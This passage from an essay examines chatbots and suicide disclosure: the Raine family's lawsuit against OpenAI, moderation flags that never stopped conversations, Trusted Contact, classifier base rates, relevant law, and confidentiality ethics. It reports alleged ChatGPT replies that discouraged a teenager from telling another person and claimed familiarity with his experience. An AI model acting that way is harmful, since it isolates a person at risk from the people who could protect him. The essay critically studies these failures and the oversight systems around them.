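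In Moore's example, Anne bears witness to her mother's decline by not looking away and by being ready to speak up. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT promised not to look away but discouraged speaking up. Adam had thought of a way to get a human witness. A friend who received that message would have had good reason to speak to Adam's parents that night.

OpenAI's moderation system estimates the probability that each message or picture contains various kinds of harmful content, including self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a probability above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The lawyers say that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". They also say that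 none of this ever stopped a conversation.

They add that the last picture Adam sent scored zero for self-harm risk, despite months of messages about suicide. If that is right, the software may have scored the picture without using his earlier messages. A person who knew him would have seen the picture very differently from a stranger.

The complaint leaves some doubt about what OpenAI knew at the time. The lawyers claim its systems tracked the crisis as it happened, but they also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests nobody ran one. A court would have to establish which scores existed while Adam was alive and whether any employee could see them.

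Another allegation concerns OpenAI's instructions to its models. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. New guidelines then instructed it to help such users "feel heard and understood" and to stay in the conversation, while pointing them towards crisis lines and other help. The lawyers think the company made this change to keep people using the product. There was also a respectable reason for it, since a flat refusal might leave a frightened person more alone. But the same passage instructed the assistant not to pretend to know what a user was going through, and saying "I've seen it all" comes close to doing that.

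Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and that Adam told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help. The full logs remain sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against them. Edelson called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT as its makers had programmed it to work.

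Both sides' figures could be correct. If ChatGPT told Adam to seek help a hundred times, the system had in some way detected that he needed it. But a friend who had recommended a helpline five times without success would probably try something else. ChatGPT had no other option because, as eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* notes, it could not alert anyone to an imminent risk of self-harm.

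No court had ruled on these claims by August 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the lawsuits share the claim that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was a defective product.

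In July, lawyers said the roughly two dozen cases could soon become fifty or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation could last for years. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

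*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

### From a message to another person

A disclosure may have to pass through several stages to reach someone who can help. The model replies to the user, and an automated classifier scores the conversation. The classifier may send it to a human reviewer, who may notify somebody outside the company. OpenAI described the first stages in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued the company. At that time, OpenAI treated people who might hurt themselves quite differently from people who might hurt others.

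| Stage | Self-harm, August 2025 | Violence against others, August 2025 | Self-harm, adult with a Trusted Contact, from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sympathy and a helpline | Training to respond safely | Sympathy, a helpline and a warning that the contact may hear |
| Classifier | Can block a harmful reply | Sends the case to reviewers | Sends the case to reviewers |
| Human reviewer | None described | Can ban the user | Decides whether to notify |
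| Outside person | None | Police, if the threat is serious and imminent | The contact, without a transcript |

The company said that, out of respect for users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. So the software was meant to respond when a user wrote about killing himself, whereas an employee might read a message about killing a neighbour.

OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where ChatGPT might offer a helpline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. The Raines' lawyers make the same point using OpenAI's published tests. GPT-4o got a perfect score on one category of self-harm tests when each test was a single message, but 73.5 per cent when the tests were conversations. OpenAI also said that a classifier sometimes failed to block a reply because it rated the content as less serious than it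 was.

ChatGPT could also miss danger when users seemed cheerful. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he has realised he is invincible and can drive all day and night. Like the user with chest pain, he is in danger but shows no distress, and ChatGPT might take his claim as playful and encourage him with curious questions.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. However, clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so it is not always clear what a correct reply would be.

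Danger can also emerge over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 39 per cent in tests of suicide and self-harm across several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 20 to 28 per cent would be much less reassuring than one from 70 to 97. That summer, Peart and colleagues still found GPT-5.5 weak at responding to scattered signs, although they tested milder signs than OpenAI did.

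In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, a feature for adults that can bring another person in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm has come up and a suggestion to check in.

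If Rottenberg had been able to name her best friend as her Trusted Contact, and had done so, the friend might have learned of the danger in time to call her. But the feature depends on people signing up before they need it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users hear about it. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked. When her colleague Megan Lim opened a new account, the app let her choose a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. Lim then asked about it, and the voice version suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

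OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it when someone types about suicidal thoughts and severe distress. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers. Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency, as a doctor's receptionist asks every patient for an emergency contact.

Some people at risk want this. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had lived through suicidal crises, and they liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they could think clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, is less sure about people who have never told anyone, because they often believe others would be better off without them. Rottenberg hid the worst from everyone close to her, so she might have been among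 the least likely to enrol.

### One right flag in eight

Reviewers can help only if the software sends them the right conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change considerably, because these signs are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the total.

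Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent checks a million users, 1,500 of whom are at risk. The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's software.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

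The classifier flags 95 per cent of the 1,500, which is 1,425 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985. So only about one in eight of its 11,410 flags is right. At the same sensitivity, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent for half its flags to be right.

A high accuracy figure can therefore mean very little. The Raines' lawyers cite an OpenAI claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. That figure presumably comes from a test set where such messages are much more common than in ordinary use. Among these million users, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.85 per cent accurate.

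Adding human reviewers makes notifications more accurate, but it also means that more people at risk are missed. If the reviewers confirmed 90 per cent of the true flags and dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, they would send about 1,283 notifications about people at risk and 999 about people who were not, so 56 per cent of the notifications would be right. But the process would miss about 217 of the 1,500 people at risk instead of 75, because the reviewers would dismiss some true flags.

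At the same rates, 900 million users would produce about 10.3 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. Its team is small, so it must see far fewer cases, partly because only people who have named a contact are covered. Setting the classifier to flag only the most alarming conversations would also reduce the number, but it would miss more people who hint at their plans.

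### What other companies and the law require

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a classifier that scans conversations in its app for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds some, a banner offers the user a helpline or a chat with a trained person. As announced, the system notifies no one else, so the user still has to contact the helpline or start the chat. This protects privacy better than notifying someone else does, and it doesn't depend on anyone having signed up. But it would have given Rottenberg much the same help she already had.

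Since January 2026, California has barred companies from offering companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion services to detect such thoughts and refer users to help. Neither law requires the company to alert another person. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for companion apps, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

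From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many of these referrals they made. A hundred referrals to one teenager would add a hundred to the total, even if he never called anyone.

Courts are now considering whether companies have a wider duty to warn people. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court rejected this argument, companies might have to read more of what their users write.

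### Whether a listener should tell

People often confide in a chatbot because they expect what they say to stay private. A user who learns that it might contact his sister may feel betrayed and stop mentioning suicide to it, or stop using it. The shooting case broadens this worry, since software built to find suicidal users could also search for people whom a government or employer wanted to identify. If most flags are wrong, a company that acted on all of them would mostly disclose the private thoughts of people in no danger.

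One reply is that doctors and therapists also break confidence, and people still confide in them. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. American health privacy rules also allow clinicians to alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, including one to the patient's own life. Therapists normally explain these limits at the start of treatment, so a patient shouldn't be surprised if her therapist has to alert someone, though she may be angry.

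The comparison with therapists supports allowing a company to tell someone more than requiring it to. Two years after *Tarasoff*, a California appeals court refused in *Bellah v. Greenson* to extend the duty to warn to the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide. Her psychiatrist could still be liable for careless treatment, but the court thought confidentiality mattered too much to require him to tell the family. A therapist also knows the patient, can ask her what she meant, and will probably see her the following week, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a conversation on a screen.

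Trusted Contact copies the better parts of clinical practice. Users choose someone they trust to be contacted instead of the police, ChatGPT warns them before anyone sends a message, and the message leaves out what they wrote. This largely answers the charge that ChatGPT is informing on users, because an informer reports people without their consent, usually to someone who doesn't care about their interests. But because the feature depends on consent, it can't help people who would never agree to it.

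The case for telling someone is stronger when the user is a child, since parents already have a duty to look after their children. Parents can receive alerts about signs of acute distress, but only if they have linked their account to their child's. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a lawsuit by parents who allege that their son asked ChatGPT about suicide in March 2026 and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died. His mother said, "I was asleep in the same house." But alerting parents automatically would endanger a child who is distressed by what a parent does to him, and he might need a trained person outside the family to hear about it first.

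### Who answers for a flag

If the Raines' lawyers are right, OpenAI's software flagged the danger to Adam hundreds of times and no person acted on it. The software was then like a hospital monitor sounding an alarm in an empty corridor. The alarm would be accurate and there would be a record of it, but nobody would be looking after the patient or taking responsibility for the danger.

The company can still answer afterwards, as OpenAI is doing in the Raine case. A denial in court counts as an answer, and the judge can make the company produce documents to support it. But the family first had to know there was something to ask about. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if the parents hadn't searched Adam's devices. Rottenberg's parents found out because a friend was curious about a laptop. So whether a company can be questioned about a danger it learned of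 depends on somebody happening to find the log.

A human reviewer can do better because they read the messages while the user is alive and decide what to do. If Adam's messages had reached a reviewer, there would have been someone besides a court to ask what they saw and why they did or didn't act. The model wouldn't need to have understood anything for this, as long as it passed on the right conversations.

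In this division of labour, the reviewer sees only what the classifier selects, and under Trusted Contact, only if the user has enrolled. When the classifier misses someone, no human witnesses the disclosure, and the company can't honestly say that it looked and judged the risk to be low. A reviewer with five minutes and a queue may also approve whatever score the software gives, as Susienka feared judges would.

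The reviewer's answer is also hard for the family to hear. A sister notified at two in the morning that self-harm has come up can call her brother at once. If he says he is fine, she has to decide whether to believe him without knowing what he wrote or the name of the reviewer who read it.
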